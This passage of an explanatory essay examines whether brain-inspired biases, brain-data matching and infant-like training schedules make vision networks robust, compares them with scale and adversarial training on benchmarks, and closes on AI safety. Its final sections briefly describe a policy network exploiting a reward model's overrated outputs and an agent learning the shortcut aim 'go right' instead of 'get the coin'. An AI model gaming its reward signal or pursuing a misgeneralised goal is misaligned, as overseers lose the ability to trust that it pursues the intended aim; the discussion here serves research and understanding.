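Two models with the same alignment score may also resemble the brain in different ways, only one of which might matter for robustness. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and untrained networks as predictors of fMRI responses in the early and middle visual areas. In some cases the two predicted the responses about equally well but captured different parts of them.

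### Whose biases are in the data?

Brain recordings are scarce, and they may contain less usable information than their size suggests. Nakamura and colleagues looked for patterns in the fMRI responses that reappeared when the same person saw the same pictures again. On average, three dimensions accounted for 88.6% of the reproducible part of a region's responses. That figure depends on the 515 pictures and the method used, but it suggests that fMRI can provide only a coarse outline of how a brain region works. This would help explain why a network guided by one person's scans remains much less robust than a person.

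More recordings would ease that problem, but adult brains would still reflect both what the animal inherited and what it has seen. A network that becomes more robust by matching an adult monkey's brain might be acquiring the results of evolution or of years of visual experience. The difference doesn't matter to an engineer, but even complete success with adult data would not settle premise 3, which claims that evolution built in part of the advantage.

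Recordings from animals at different ages could help show whether the benefit of matching networks to brains comes from inheritance. Researchers could train one group of networks to match young animals that have seen very little, and another to match adults of the same species, with equally clean data from both. If the young animals' responses gave most of the benefit, inheritance would be the likelier source. If only the adults' responses helped, the benefit would depend on experience or later maturation, and raising some animals with restricted vision could help separate those two. The necessary data for people don't exist yet. The scans of two-month-old babies used 36 pictures, which gives 630 pairs to compare, while the mouse experiment used 5,000 pictures, which gives about 12.5 million pairs.

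## Copying development

Engineers can copy the timing of visual development, which is narrower than copying the responses of an adult brain. Genes influence when a baby becomes able to see fine detail, faint contrast and colour, and so which features the baby can learn from first. This timing is an inductive bias, and it is compact enough to pass easily through the genomic bottleneck.

Training on degraded images in no particular order makes networks more robust. To copy development, training should start with the most degraded images.

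### Children who begin with sharper vision

Some babies are born with dense cataracts that prevent them from seeing patterns. If surgeons remove the cataracts months or years later, the child's visual system is more mature than a newborn's, so the first images are sharper and more colourful. Many of these children have lasting difficulty with faces, particularly with how the features are arranged.

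In 2018 Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that starting with sharp vision caused the problem. A blurred face has few small details, so a newborn has to combine information from the whole face, while a child who starts with clearer vision can rely on the details. They tested the idea on a convolutional network. When training began with blurred faces, the network developed filters that covered larger areas, and it recognised faces across a wider range of blur.

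In 2024, members of the same group made a similar argument about colour. They tested ten children who had gained sight late. Removing colour from pictures made these children much worse at recognising objects but didn't affect normally sighted children of the same age. Newborns see little colour, so they may have to learn from light and dark first.

The older explanation is that vision has a critical period, during which the brain needs normal input to develop properly. Children treated late both miss that period and start with sharper vision, so their results can't separate the two possible causes. Their eyesight also often remains poorer than normal, which could directly affect how they do on the tests. The network simulations show that starting with sharp vision could produce such deficits, but not that it does in children.

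The two explanations may also overlap. *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks* (Mohapatra, 2026) turned measurements of infant senses into filters for each age and trained small networks on the filtered input over a simulated first year. A critical period emerged without being built in, so it could itself be a result of learning in stages. At the newborn stage, the network's responses contained no usable information about where a toy was (R² = 0.00), while a network trained directly on the same input accounted for 57% of the variation in the toy's position. Blurring a network's training images therefore imitates only some of a newborn's limitations.

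### From infant eyesight to training images

Tim Kietzmann and colleagues at the University of Osnabrück and the Free University of Berlin developed the most detailed version of this approach, the developmental visual diet. Their work has appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil* (2026). They collected measurements of acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to the age of 25 and fitted a smooth curve to each. They used these curves to alter a network's training images, so that the images improved as the network "aged".

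For acuity, they blurred each image with a Gaussian filter of width

σ = 4 × (w / 100) × (20/600) / x

Here w is the width of the image in pixels and x is the acuity, written as a fraction. A person with 20/600 vision, roughly a newborn's level, has to be 20 feet away to see what a normally sighted adult sees from 600. For an image 224 pixels wide, the formula gives:

| Acuity | Width of blur (σ) |
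|---|---|
| 20/600 | 9.0 pixels |
| 20/200 | 3.0 pixels |
| 20/60 | 0.9 pixels |
| 20/20 | 0.3 pixels |

To reduce colour, they mixed each image with a grey copy of itself. When colour sensitivity was 25% of the adult level, the mixture was three parts grey copy to one part original.

Contrast took more work. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of striped patterns, from coarse to fine. The researchers deleted every pattern whose power fell below

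T = P_max × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is age in months. The constants β and λ set how high the threshold starts and how quickly it falls. With β at 0.0001, at birth a pattern must have at least one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power to be kept. When C reaches one half, the threshold falls to one twenty-thousandth of that power, and after λ months it also shrinks in proportion to age.

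Blur mainly removes fine patterns, even high-contrast ones, while the contrast threshold removes faint patterns of any size. In an image of a black dog on snow, the threshold can remove much of the fur's faint texture but leave the dog's shape, because its outline has high contrast.

### A higher shape bias, at some cost

The main experiments trained ResNet-50 for 300 epochs on 1.5 million photographs from 565 everyday categories. The ordinary network, used for comparison, was trained on images with the same random alterations as the networks with the diet, including some blur and loss of colour.

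The strongest version of the diet raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90. A milder version gave up some of that increase for slightly better accuracy and reached 0.70. The versions differ in how fast the network ages:

| Months of development per epoch | Epoch at which the network reaches age 25 | Epochs left with adult vision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 75 | 225 |

A network that ages slowly spends more of its training on coarse, high-contrast shapes and less on fine detail. This can lower its accuracy, because some categories depend on that detail. Slower ageing usually made networks more robust to distortions and attacks, so an engineer has to balance accuracy against robustness.

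The researchers also trained networks with only part of the diet. Contrast development alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for acuity development alone. This was surprising because most earlier work had concentrated on blur. Contrast development also improved robustness to most distortions, while acuity development did little against noise or weather.

This comparison is uncertain, partly because the researchers trained only one network for each combination. They also adjusted β and λ, which control the contrast threshold, while exploring the trade-off between accuracy and shape bias, but the blur formula had no equivalent settings. Contrast may have done better partly because its filter was stronger or better tuned. The match to infants is also approximate, because different experiments give different absolute thresholds.

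### Hidden shapes, bad weather and weak attacks

Shape bias is measured with the disputed test that puts shape and texture in conflict, so results from other tests matter. One uses scenes arranged to form a larger shape, such as a village whose buildings and streets make the outline of a cat. Networks trained with the diet recognised these hidden shapes better than any other model in the comparison, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Those two models are now old and had to answer with one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the result provides little evidence about current systems.

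On the same test, networks trained on photographs repainted in other styles were poor at finding hidden shapes, despite their high shape bias. A network can evidently learn to ignore texture without learning to put a large shape together, and the diet seems to help with both.

The diet also improved accuracy on 16 kinds of distortion. At high severity, accuracy was about twice that of the ordinary network for noise, blur and weather such as rain and snow, and three to four times as high for problems such as missing pixels and heavy compression. Neither blur training nor matching V1 had helped much with weather. On blurred objects and faces, the network's accuracy fell at about the same rate as people's.

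The results for adversarial attacks need more caution. These are the accuracies at the highest strength tested, for the version that ages two months per epoch:

| Attack | Ordinary network | With the diet |
|---|---|---|
| One step, limit on each pixel | 17% | 40% |
| One step, limit on the total change | 13% | 32% |
| Many small steps | 11% | 39% |

The strongest many-step attack could change each pixel value by only 0.001 of its range, about a sixteenth of the 4/255 allowed in the tests of strong defended classifiers that Reznik and colleagues describe. The diet makes a network harder to fool with very faint changes, but these results don't show that the network could withstand a serious attack.

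Adversarially trained networks also did well against gradient-based attacks. Networks trained on the diet did better against random noise and took less than a quarter of the computing time to train. The researchers classed random noise as a "black-box attack", but it is another corruption test, because the noise isn't chosen to fool a particular network.

### The same images in a different order

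To test whether the diet works because it follows the order of development or only because it adds degraded images, the researchers shuffled the simulated ages, so that a network might see newborn vision in one epoch and adult vision in the next. Networks trained in the natural order made more decisions based on shape than those trained on shuffled ages, and their shape bias stayed higher from a simulated age of 20 months onwards.

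A simplified case shows how order could have a lasting effect. Suppose a network adds up evidence from shape, s, and texture, t, and gives the right label a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + t))

Each training step increases the shape weight s and the texture weight t in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the right answer. If both cues are available from the start, s and t grow together, and the network favours neither cue when they conflict. If texture is missing until s reaches 3, p is already 95%, so little error remains for texture to correct. Once texture appears, both weights grow equally, so s stays 3 above t however long training continues. Even if t grew twice as fast, it would equal s only when both reached 6. By then p would be above 99.999% and learning would have almost stopped.

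This can happen only if the early images are good enough to solve most of the task. In 2021 Jang and Tong trained networks on blurred images that gradually became clear. Networks that learned faces stayed robust to blur, but those that learned objects lost that robustness as the images sharpened. The object networks may still have been making too many errors on blurred images, so they kept learning from fine detail once it appeared. That would fit the weak effect of acuity alone in the developmental diet. It would also explain why blur helped more against noise when Jang and Tong mixed it in throughout training.

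The shuffled control is good evidence that order affects shape bias, but it doesn't establish that the natural order also makes the network robust to corruptions and attacks. A third group trained in reverse order, from adult vision to newborn vision, would test whether poor images have a special effect when they come first or whether any gradual change is better than random jumps.

Other work has studied the order in which babies see things. Neuroscience News' *Visual Diet Shapes Development in Infants* describes head-camera recordings in which young infants look at simple, high-contrast things such as lights and the corners of ceilings. Models learned better when they received infants' images in developmental order than in random order. So babies may simplify their own early training by where they look, as well as through their immature eyesight.

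### A shorter infancy

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried a different schedule that covers only the first year and leaves out contrast. Their networks learned without labels from videos in which the camera circles objects. Over 30 epochs, the images went from almost grey to full colour and from blurred to sharp. The blur started at 4 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, less than half the newborn blur in the other diet.

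They added a third ingredient, continuity in time. The training objective rewarded the network for describing neighbouring frames similarly, much like the objective for the transformer that learned from a virtual chick's chamber. After this simulated infancy, the remaining 70% of training used ordinary image alterations but kept the objective for neighbouring frames.

Cai and colleagues tested the networks on ten datasets, including corrupted images, silhouettes and judgements of depth. Each part of the diet improved robustness, and the combined method did better than standard training on both familiar and new kinds of images. It also worked on about 35,000 frames from a child's head camera. A developmental schedule can therefore help without a contrast threshold or labels, although the large effect of contrast in the other experiments suggests that the threshold would have been useful.

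The combined method doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the standard networks lacked the objective for neighbouring frames. A preference for shape over colour can also develop without an early period of poor eyesight. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on the views of simulated agents moving through a virtual world. The transformers went from grouping images by colour to grouping them by shape, and controlled-rearing experiments showed that many different views of the same object produced the change.

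### Training before the first photograph

Visual development begins before birth, when waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, tested what a transformer could learn from such waves alone. They simulated the waves with settings for chicks, producing up to 160,000 images, and trained transformers to form similar representations of images that occurred within the same 300 milliseconds.

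Three kinds of structure emerged that the untrained transformers had lacked:

- Early layers responded to the angle of lines in an orderly way, so that lines at similar angles produced similar responses.
- Later layers grouped objects by shape instead of colour.
- Each successive layer drew on a larger part of the image, as successive areas of the visual cortex do.

More training images strengthened all three. When the researchers scrambled the order of the frames, none of the three developed, so the smooth movement of the waves must have been essential. Earlier experiments had produced edge detectors by training convolutional networks on retinal waves, but transformers have less spatial structure built in, so they are a better test of what the waves can supply.

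Pandey and colleagues go too far in concluding that genes need not play a central role in organising the visual system. Genes build the cells that produce the waves, and mice with disrupted early waves still keep the overall order of their visual maps. The shape result is also weaker than it seems, because real retinal waves contain no colour and so give a learner little basis for grouping things by colour.

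The researchers examined how the transformers were organised, not whether they recognised objects under blur, noise or adversarial attack. They suggest that a prenatal phase could make machines more brain-like, but the experiment doesn't show that such a phase would make them more robust.

Even noise without any pattern can prepare a network to learn. In 2024 Cheon, Lee and Paik trained networks on random images with random labels before giving them real data. They used feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random connections. Standard backpropagation instead uses an exact copy of the forward weights, which a brain probably doesn't have. Training on noise aligned the forward weights with the random feedback connections, so the network then learned real data much faster.

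This experiment did measure a form of robust generalisation. The noise left the network with simpler weights, and after ordinary training it did better on data that differed from its training set. But the noise mainly brought the network's forward and backward connections into agreement, rather than producing edge detectors or a map. Most engineers use backpropagation, which doesn't need that agreement, so the gain in speed may not carry over to their networks.

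### Did evolution choose the schedule?

The usefulness of poor early vision doesn't prove that evolution selected for it. A baby's eyes and brain are still growing, and good vision may simply take time to develop. Parents feed and protect human infants for years, so selection against poor early vision may be weak.

*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* argues that impoverished early input has an adaptive role. It describes benefits from starting with such input in acuity, colour and prenatal hearing, and found that training networks in a developmental order made them process overall shape more as people do. The similarity across the senses may be a sign of adaptation, but slow growth would also make all of them start out poor.

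Chicks see well enough to follow an object soon after hatching, yet they still learn to recognise it from new angles. A long period of poor vision therefore isn't necessary for that kind of robustness, at least in birds. Better evidence that slow visual development is an adaptation would be a visual ability that matures later than the growth of the eye and brain requires, together with signs that the delay improves adult vision.

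Slow growth could also have come first, and the brain's learning rules could then have adapted to it. In that case, starting with sharp vision could harm a child even if poor early vision was never an advantage in itself. So the cataract results can't show why the schedule evolved, even if they show that disrupting it causes harm.

The schedule can help a machine whatever its origin, because it withholds texture until the network has learned something about shape. Infobae quotes Kietzmann as saying that it hardly affects training time, and that the finished network runs at its original speed on sharp images. Engineers can also change the schedule freely. Cai and colleagues chose the length of their simulated infancy by searching for the setting that performed best, which is a good method but doesn't show that a baby's timetable is ideal.

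Researchers could test the strong claim about biology by comparing the infant schedule with an arbitrary one that removes the same total amount of information. If the arbitrary schedule worked equally well, the useful bias would be "strong patterns first", and the measurements from infants would have been a convenient way to find it. That bias would still be wrong for some tasks, such as reading medical scans, where the faint texture that the schedule removes first may be the only sign of disease.

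## What built-in biases add beyond scale, and what that means for AI safety

Premise 5 is that biological biases give machines robustness that more data, larger models or ordinary training don't supply as well or as cheaply. Most of the experiments with simulated V1, brain recordings and infant vision compared two similar, fairly small networks, one with the bias and one without. But an engineer with a large budget has to choose whether to spend it on the bias or on data and computing power.

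### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for data and computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the only ways to improve a program. Over slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and a general method that can use it overtakes the hand-built one.

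Sutton also advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to describe space, objects or symmetries, because "their complexity is endless", and to build in only the methods that can discover such things. He would presumably leave out the assumption that solid objects keep their shape, even if chicks inherit it.

Vision was one of his examples. Early programs searched for edges or simple solids, but by 2019 neural networks had replaced them, keeping little more than convolution and a few kinds of invariance. A year later, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google removed much of the convolution too. Their vision transformers, when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. A large transformer was less accurate than a smaller one (76.5% against 77.9%). When trained on about 300 million photographs, the large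 one reached 87.1% accuracy. The largest reached 88.6%, compared with 87.5% for a leading convolutional network, and needed about a quarter of the computing time.

In a simple model, more data can reverse which of two learners has the lower error. Suppose that after n training examples a flexible learner has an error of 400/√n percent, while a learner with a built-in assumption has an error of 3 + 100/√n percent. The assumption leaves less to learn, but it is slightly wrong, so it adds three percentage points of error that no amount of data can remove.

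| Training examples | Flexible learner | Learner with the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.6% | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 3.1% |

For this purpose, n should count only the examples that help decide the question. If no photograph shows a cat with elephant skin, n is zero for the choice between shape and texture, and adding a billion photographs of ordinary cats leaves it at zero. Sutton's lesson therefore applies best when a larger dataset is also more varied. The larger datasets that helped networks overtake people on noisy and low-contrast images were probably also more varied.

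The gap between the two designs has since narrowed considerably. Engineers found ways to train transformers on ImageNet alone, mainly by altering the pictures in many ways, and this variety made up for some of the missing structure. Others put some of the structure back. The Swin transformer, for example, restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches from stage to stage, much as a convolutional network builds up from local detail. This history supports Sutton's view that hard biases can hold a network back once it has enough data, but it doesn't show that spatial structure has become useless.

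Sutton also objects to building in what researchers think they know. An evolved bias doesn't quite fit that description, because evolution is itself a general search that used an enormous amount of trial and error. But engineers can't copy the result directly. They have to work out what the bias is, which brings back human guesswork.

### Larger models, less like brains

If scale led to the same solution that evolution found, engineers wouldn't need to study brains at all. For some years this seemed to be happening, because networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting the responses of neurons in IT. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that the trend has stopped and in some cases reversed. (This is the same Drew Linsley who in 2021 called the results of the bet on huge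 data "unbelievable".)

On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares models with neural recordings, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet matched the inferior temporal cortex (IT) better, up to about 70% accuracy. The best networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, the best match was worse.

To check this, the researchers took hundreds of networks from a public library and tested them on another set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural scenes. They measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture, for which human scores exist. About 30% of the networks (111) were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

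A third comparison used an online game called ClickMe, in which people taught a virtual student to recognise objects by highlighting the parts of a picture that mattered. The researchers compared the areas people highlighted with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest match was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people less, and some relied on backgrounds, the general statistics of the picture, or watermarks and printed labels.

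Among the less accurate networks, those trained on more data matched IT better, but neither data, size nor architecture explained how well the more accurate ones matched it. This is perhaps partly because the more accurate networks are more alike, which leaves less variation to explain. The downward trends also follow only the best-matching network at each level of accuracy, so a few exceptional networks can strongly influence them.

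These results are evidence against the idea that scale alone will produce human-like vision. They don't show that larger models are less robust, because a network can handle noise well while using features that people ignore. Relying on watermarks is more worrying, because they are a shortcut that will eventually be missing.

Linsley and colleagues reversed the decline by rewarding networks during training for using the same parts of a picture as people did. This "harmonization" improved the match to IT and made the networks' reactions to adversarial attacks more like people's. But the bias came from human judgements, not from copied wiring. They recommend more natural training data, such as simulated worlds in which objects move, and learning objectives closer to those of animals. They still value biological constraints such as recurrence when data are scarce. But they move much of the way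 towards Sutton's position by conceding that these constraints are hard to scale up and that a less constrained network might learn the same strategies from the right data.

### Attacks of equal strength

People's clearest remaining advantage is against adversarial attacks, so this is a natural place to look for something that biology could add. But scores can be compared only if the attacks were equally strong. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, maintain public leaderboards that put every network through AutoAttack with the same limit on the change to each pixel value. For ImageNet the limit is 4/255. The entries include these:

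| Network | Ordinary photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L (transformer), adversarially trained | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional), adversarially trained | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (2020) | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (2019) | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.5% | 0.0% |

In the spring of 2026 the newest entries dated from 2024, so better networks may exist.

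The ResNet-50 with a simulated V1 scored 51.1% under attack, but on an easier test than the leaderboard's. Where the attacks limited the change to each pixel, the limit was only 1/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 52.3% in the same test, and one with almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs scores 29.2% on the leaderboard. If the V1 network's score dropped as much on the leaderboard, it would be about half the leaders'. It could well drop further because, unlike adversarial training, a simulated V1 doesn't directly prepare a network for attacks. The networks matched to mouse brains and those trained on simulated infant vision showed their gains against changes even smaller than 1/255.

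The V1 network has no official score because Croce and colleagues exclude networks that use randomness, which can make attacks fail without making a network much more robust. Most of the V1 network's gain comes from noise, so the rule excludes the mechanism that would need testing.

The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, includes a mechanism familiar from models of the brain. Only the k most active units in a layer stay on, as if they had inhibited the rest. A network with this rule was 18.5% accurate under AutoAttack when changes to each pixel were limited to 8/255. RobustBench lists 7.4% as the best known estimate of its accuracy under attack, based on a more persistent attack. An attack designed for the defence reduced a related network's accuracy to 0.16%.

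Scale has done much better on the same list. A standard method of adversarial training from 2018 scores 44.0%, and the current leader scores 73.7%. The leader trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, compared with only 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Attacks that people would barely notice still lower its accuracy by 20 percentage points, so scale hasn't solved the problem either.

Resistance to attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to corruptions such as fog, so the two need separate comparisons. In one test with the thickest simulated fog, an ordinary network recognised 74.4% of small photographs, while three adversarially trained networks recognised between 22.0% and 38.8%. On ImageNet-C, the standard ResNet-50 scores 39.5% and the best entry, a transformer, scores 67.6%. The V1 network scored 40.0% in its own paper.

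On these benchmarks, ordinary engineering performs much better than anything copied from brains. The remaining argument for premise 5 is that training with a simulated V1 or simulated infant vision takes less computing time than adversarial training, which is useful if a modest gain is enough.

### When a built-in bias is still worth having

A built-in bias is most valuable when examples are scarce and nobody can get more, as with scans of a rare disease. In the experiments with unfamiliar alphabets, convolution likewise helped more when the training tasks covered less.

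Even a very large dataset can also contain too few examples of a rare case. Suppose a dangerous combination of glare and rain appears in one picture out of 100,000. A training set of a million pictures contains about ten examples of it, and a network can get all ten wrong with no visible effect on its average score. A fleet of vehicles that takes a million pictures a day will encounter the combination about ten times a day. If errors could do serious harm, a mechanism that handles such cases without examples is useful. Divisive normalisation is a plausible one because it removes most of the effect of low contrast from any picture, including kinds missing from the training data.

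A built-in bias is risky because its assumption applies everywhere, even when it is wrong. Engineers therefore need an independent reason to believe the assumption holds where they will use the machine.

Convolution shares filters across the image, which saves a great deal of memory in devices such as battery-powered cameras that can't store billions of weights. It is less clear that small networks gain more robustness from convolution than large ones do. The ImageNet leaderboard includes convolutional networks and transformers that one group of researchers trained by the same method. Under attack, the convolutional network was 1.5 points ahead of the transformer at nearly 90 million weights and 1.4 points ahead at 20 to 30 million. Both transformers had a few convolutional layers at the front, so the comparison probably understates what convolution contributes.

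### Sight and movement, but probably not mathematics

People also learn to drive, program and prove theorems, often with far less practice than a machine needs. Evolved biases may explain robust vision, but in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025, the AlexNet co-author and OpenAI co-founder said they were unlikely to explain this kind of learning.

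Sutskever thinks there is "a pretty strong case" that evolution has given us a lot for vision, hearing and movement. He remembers being excited about cars at the age of five, and believes he could already recognise them well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution had time to build a strong prior. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for that. Sutskever argues that if people also learn them quickly and reliably, their ability to learn probably comes from something more fundamental than a complicated prior, and that people may "just have better machine learning".

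This argument is about how much practice models need and whether what they learn carries over to other tasks, not about how able they are. As Patel pointed out in the interview, models were already better than the average person at mathematics and coding.

The argument is weaker than it sounds because new skills can use old biases. People read with a visual system that evolved for other purposes, and a student who draws a diagram to solve an equation may be using inherited spatial abilities. Sutskever first included language in his list of recent skills, then put more weight on mathematics and coding, which was sensible because speech is much older than programming.

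Even if Sutskever is right, the advantage could still be evolved, because natural selection produced the human way of learning along with the rest of the brain. His argument is against separate priors for each subject and in favour of a general way of learning, which Sutton would not object to building in. Sutskever said he had ideas about the principle behind it but couldn't discuss them freely.

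### Is pretraining a kind of evolution?

Pretraining, the first stage of training a large language model, teaches it to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection. Some researchers think pretraining already plays the role that evolution plays for animals. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, called it "crappy evolution". A zebra can run after its mother minutes after birth, so it must start life with a great deal built in. Engineers don't know how to rerun the evolution that produced this, but they can give a network a useful starting point by training it to imitate text from the internet. Karpathy said the results were more like "ghosts" than animals, because they come from imitating people and not from natural selection.

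Patel objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Pretraining also lacks a constraint as tight as the genomic bottleneck. The 70 billion weights of one version of Llama 3, a modest-sized language model by current standards, take up about 1.1 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each, nearly 190 times the capacity of the human genome. A model is therefore under much less pressure to keep only general rules.

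Karpathy replied that pretraining gives a model both facts and general procedures, including the ability to learn from examples in its input without any change to its weights. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts and therefore do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the general procedures, which he calls a "cognitive core". This is close to Zador's suggestion that a small genome favours rules that work across many situations.

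Patel's distinction is too sharp for biology, since animals can inherit fairly specific things, such as burrow designs and a fear of foxes. But he is right that similar starting abilities can come from very different processes, and the process may affect what happens in unfamiliar conditions. Pretraining shows that engineers can create strong biases without copying biology, but we can't tell from a model's skill on familiar material whether those biases are as dependable as inherited ones.

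### What neuroscientists propose for AI safety

People are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they usually cope with conditions they haven't met before. They also explore without constantly injuring themselves, understand what others mean, and can cooperate. Neuroscientists have therefore drawn up a roadmap for making AI safer by studying the brain. Its proposals for sensory systems include copying the brain's representations and architecture, and building more robust perception and movement by imitating brain recordings and models of bodies. It also includes proposals to fine-tune AI systems on brain data and to use neuroscience methods to study what happens inside artificial networks.

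The roadmap calls these ideas underexplored and assesses them critically. The evidence for sensory systems is mixed so far, because matching brain recordings makes small networks more robust, but much less than adversarial training does.

Better perception would still prevent some accidents. A classifier that recognised pneumonia from the lungs rather than from a metal token in the X-ray would be safer in a new hospital. An AI agent that reads web pages as images would be safer if a slightly altered picture couldn't make it misread a button. In both cases the system's aim is acceptable, and it fails because it misreads an image.

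### A misread input or a wrong aim

A system can also read its input correctly and do harm because it has the wrong aim. To keep the two failures apart, suppose that a system receives an input x and chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of a = Σₛ P(s | x) × C(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, P(s | x) is the probability the system assigns to that state given x, and C(a, s) is the cost its objective assigns to taking action a in that state. Perception supplies P, and C encodes the system's aim.

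Suppose a delivery robot can stop or drive on. The penalty is 1 for the delay of stopping and 1,000 for driving into a person. Glare on the lens leads the robot to estimate the probability of a person ahead at 0.0005. The expected penalty for driving on is then 0.5, so it doesn't stop. With more robust vision, the estimate is 0.99, the expected penalty is 990, and the robot stops.

Suppose the designers rewarded fast deliveries and forgot to include collisions. The penalty for driving on is then zero whether the estimate is 0.0005 or 0.99, so better vision would not change the robot's decision. If the objective rewarded something harmful, better vision would make the robot more effective at it, just as good eyesight can help a burglar.

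Tests of perception can't reveal this kind of failure, so a high score on them is almost no evidence that a system has an acceptable aim. Two robots with the same P and different Cs would give identical answers about every blurred, noisy or adversarial picture and differ only in what they did next.

The distinction is less clear when a system has to learn its aim. If an agent is trained on a game where a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so the agent's inductive bias determines which it learns. If it learns the shortcut, "go right", as its aim, it will run past a coin in the middle of the level even though it can see the coin clearly.

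A similar problem arises when engineers train one network to predict which outputs people will approve of, then train a second to produce outputs that the first scores highly. The second network in effect searches for outputs that the first overrates, much as an attacker searches for adversarial examples. The first network therefore needs to be robust specifically in judging what people value.

Sutskever made this point more generally to Patel, describing a system's ability to learn human values as "fragile" and asking whether such problems were all instances of unreliable generalisation. If so, a principle that improved generalisation everywhere would help systems learn values as well as perceive. A better front end for images wouldn't help them learn values, because Gabor filters contain nothing about what people value. But a system that generalised perfectly from a badly chosen objective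 would still pursue that objective.

### Copying evolved objectives

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, think engineers have been studying the wrong part of the brain. Both emphasise the signals that guide what the brain learns and pursues. In Byrnes's account, much of the brain, including the cortex, learns nearly from scratch during life, while a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that supply drives and rewards. On this view, the inherited feature most relevant to safety is whatever makes most people care about others, and a better model of V1 would not include it.

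Unlike robust perception, this proposal addresses C directly. A set of rewards could also pass easily through the genomic bottleneck. Patel raised a version of this idea in the Sutskever interview. The brainstem can't understand what success means in a modern society, but it seems able to make the much more intelligent cortex pursue that success. He wondered whether this was an example of successful alignment.

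Nobody knows how evolution makes people want the respect of their neighbours. Sutskever told Patel that it is easy to see how genes could create a liking for certain smells, because they only have to connect a chemical sensor to the cells that signal reward. No sensor detects respect, so the brain has to infer it from a lot of other information. He considered whether evolution makes activity at a fixed location in the cortex rewarding, but thought this was probably false, because some people lose half their brain in childhood and the functions of the missing regions move to the other half.

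Byrnes has suggested another route, in which crude innate detectors train more sophisticated learned ones. For example, a simple circuit might react to anything that scuttles like a spider. Other parts of the brain would learn to predict that reaction, and would eventually produce it in response to the word "spider" alone. An innate attraction to three dark blobs could start a similar process for faces and then for people. This is a plausible hypothesis about how social feelings might develop, but it isn't yet detailed enough for an engineer to copy.

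Even a correct copy might not be safe. Natural selection favoured social feelings that helped our ancestors to reproduce, including jealousy and hostility to outsiders as well as kindness. Drives can also misfire in new surroundings. Sutskever thinks simple emotions have held up well because their simplicity makes them useful in a wide range of situations, but he gives hunger as an exception, since it guides people badly when food is plentiful. An AI system would be much further from the ancestral environment than modern humans are. It might not need anyone's help or fear anyone's disapproval, and human kindness may depend partly on both.

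Sutskever suggested building AI that cares about all sentient life, meaning all beings that can feel. He thinks this might be easier than making it care only about people, because he expects such an AI to be sentient too. In his view, people empathise with animals because we model others with the same circuits we use to model ourselves. Patel replied that most sentient beings might one day be AIs, so a system with this aim wouldn't necessarily put human interests first.

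Researchers could use simulations to begin testing the idea of copying evolved objectives. They could give agents a few simple social rewards, let them learn among other agents, and then change the conditions, for instance by making some agents so capable that they no longer needed the rest. If the capable agents kept helping the others, the rewards would have produced an aim that survives at least one important distribution shift. If they stopped, their earlier cooperation would have depended on the conditions in which they learned.
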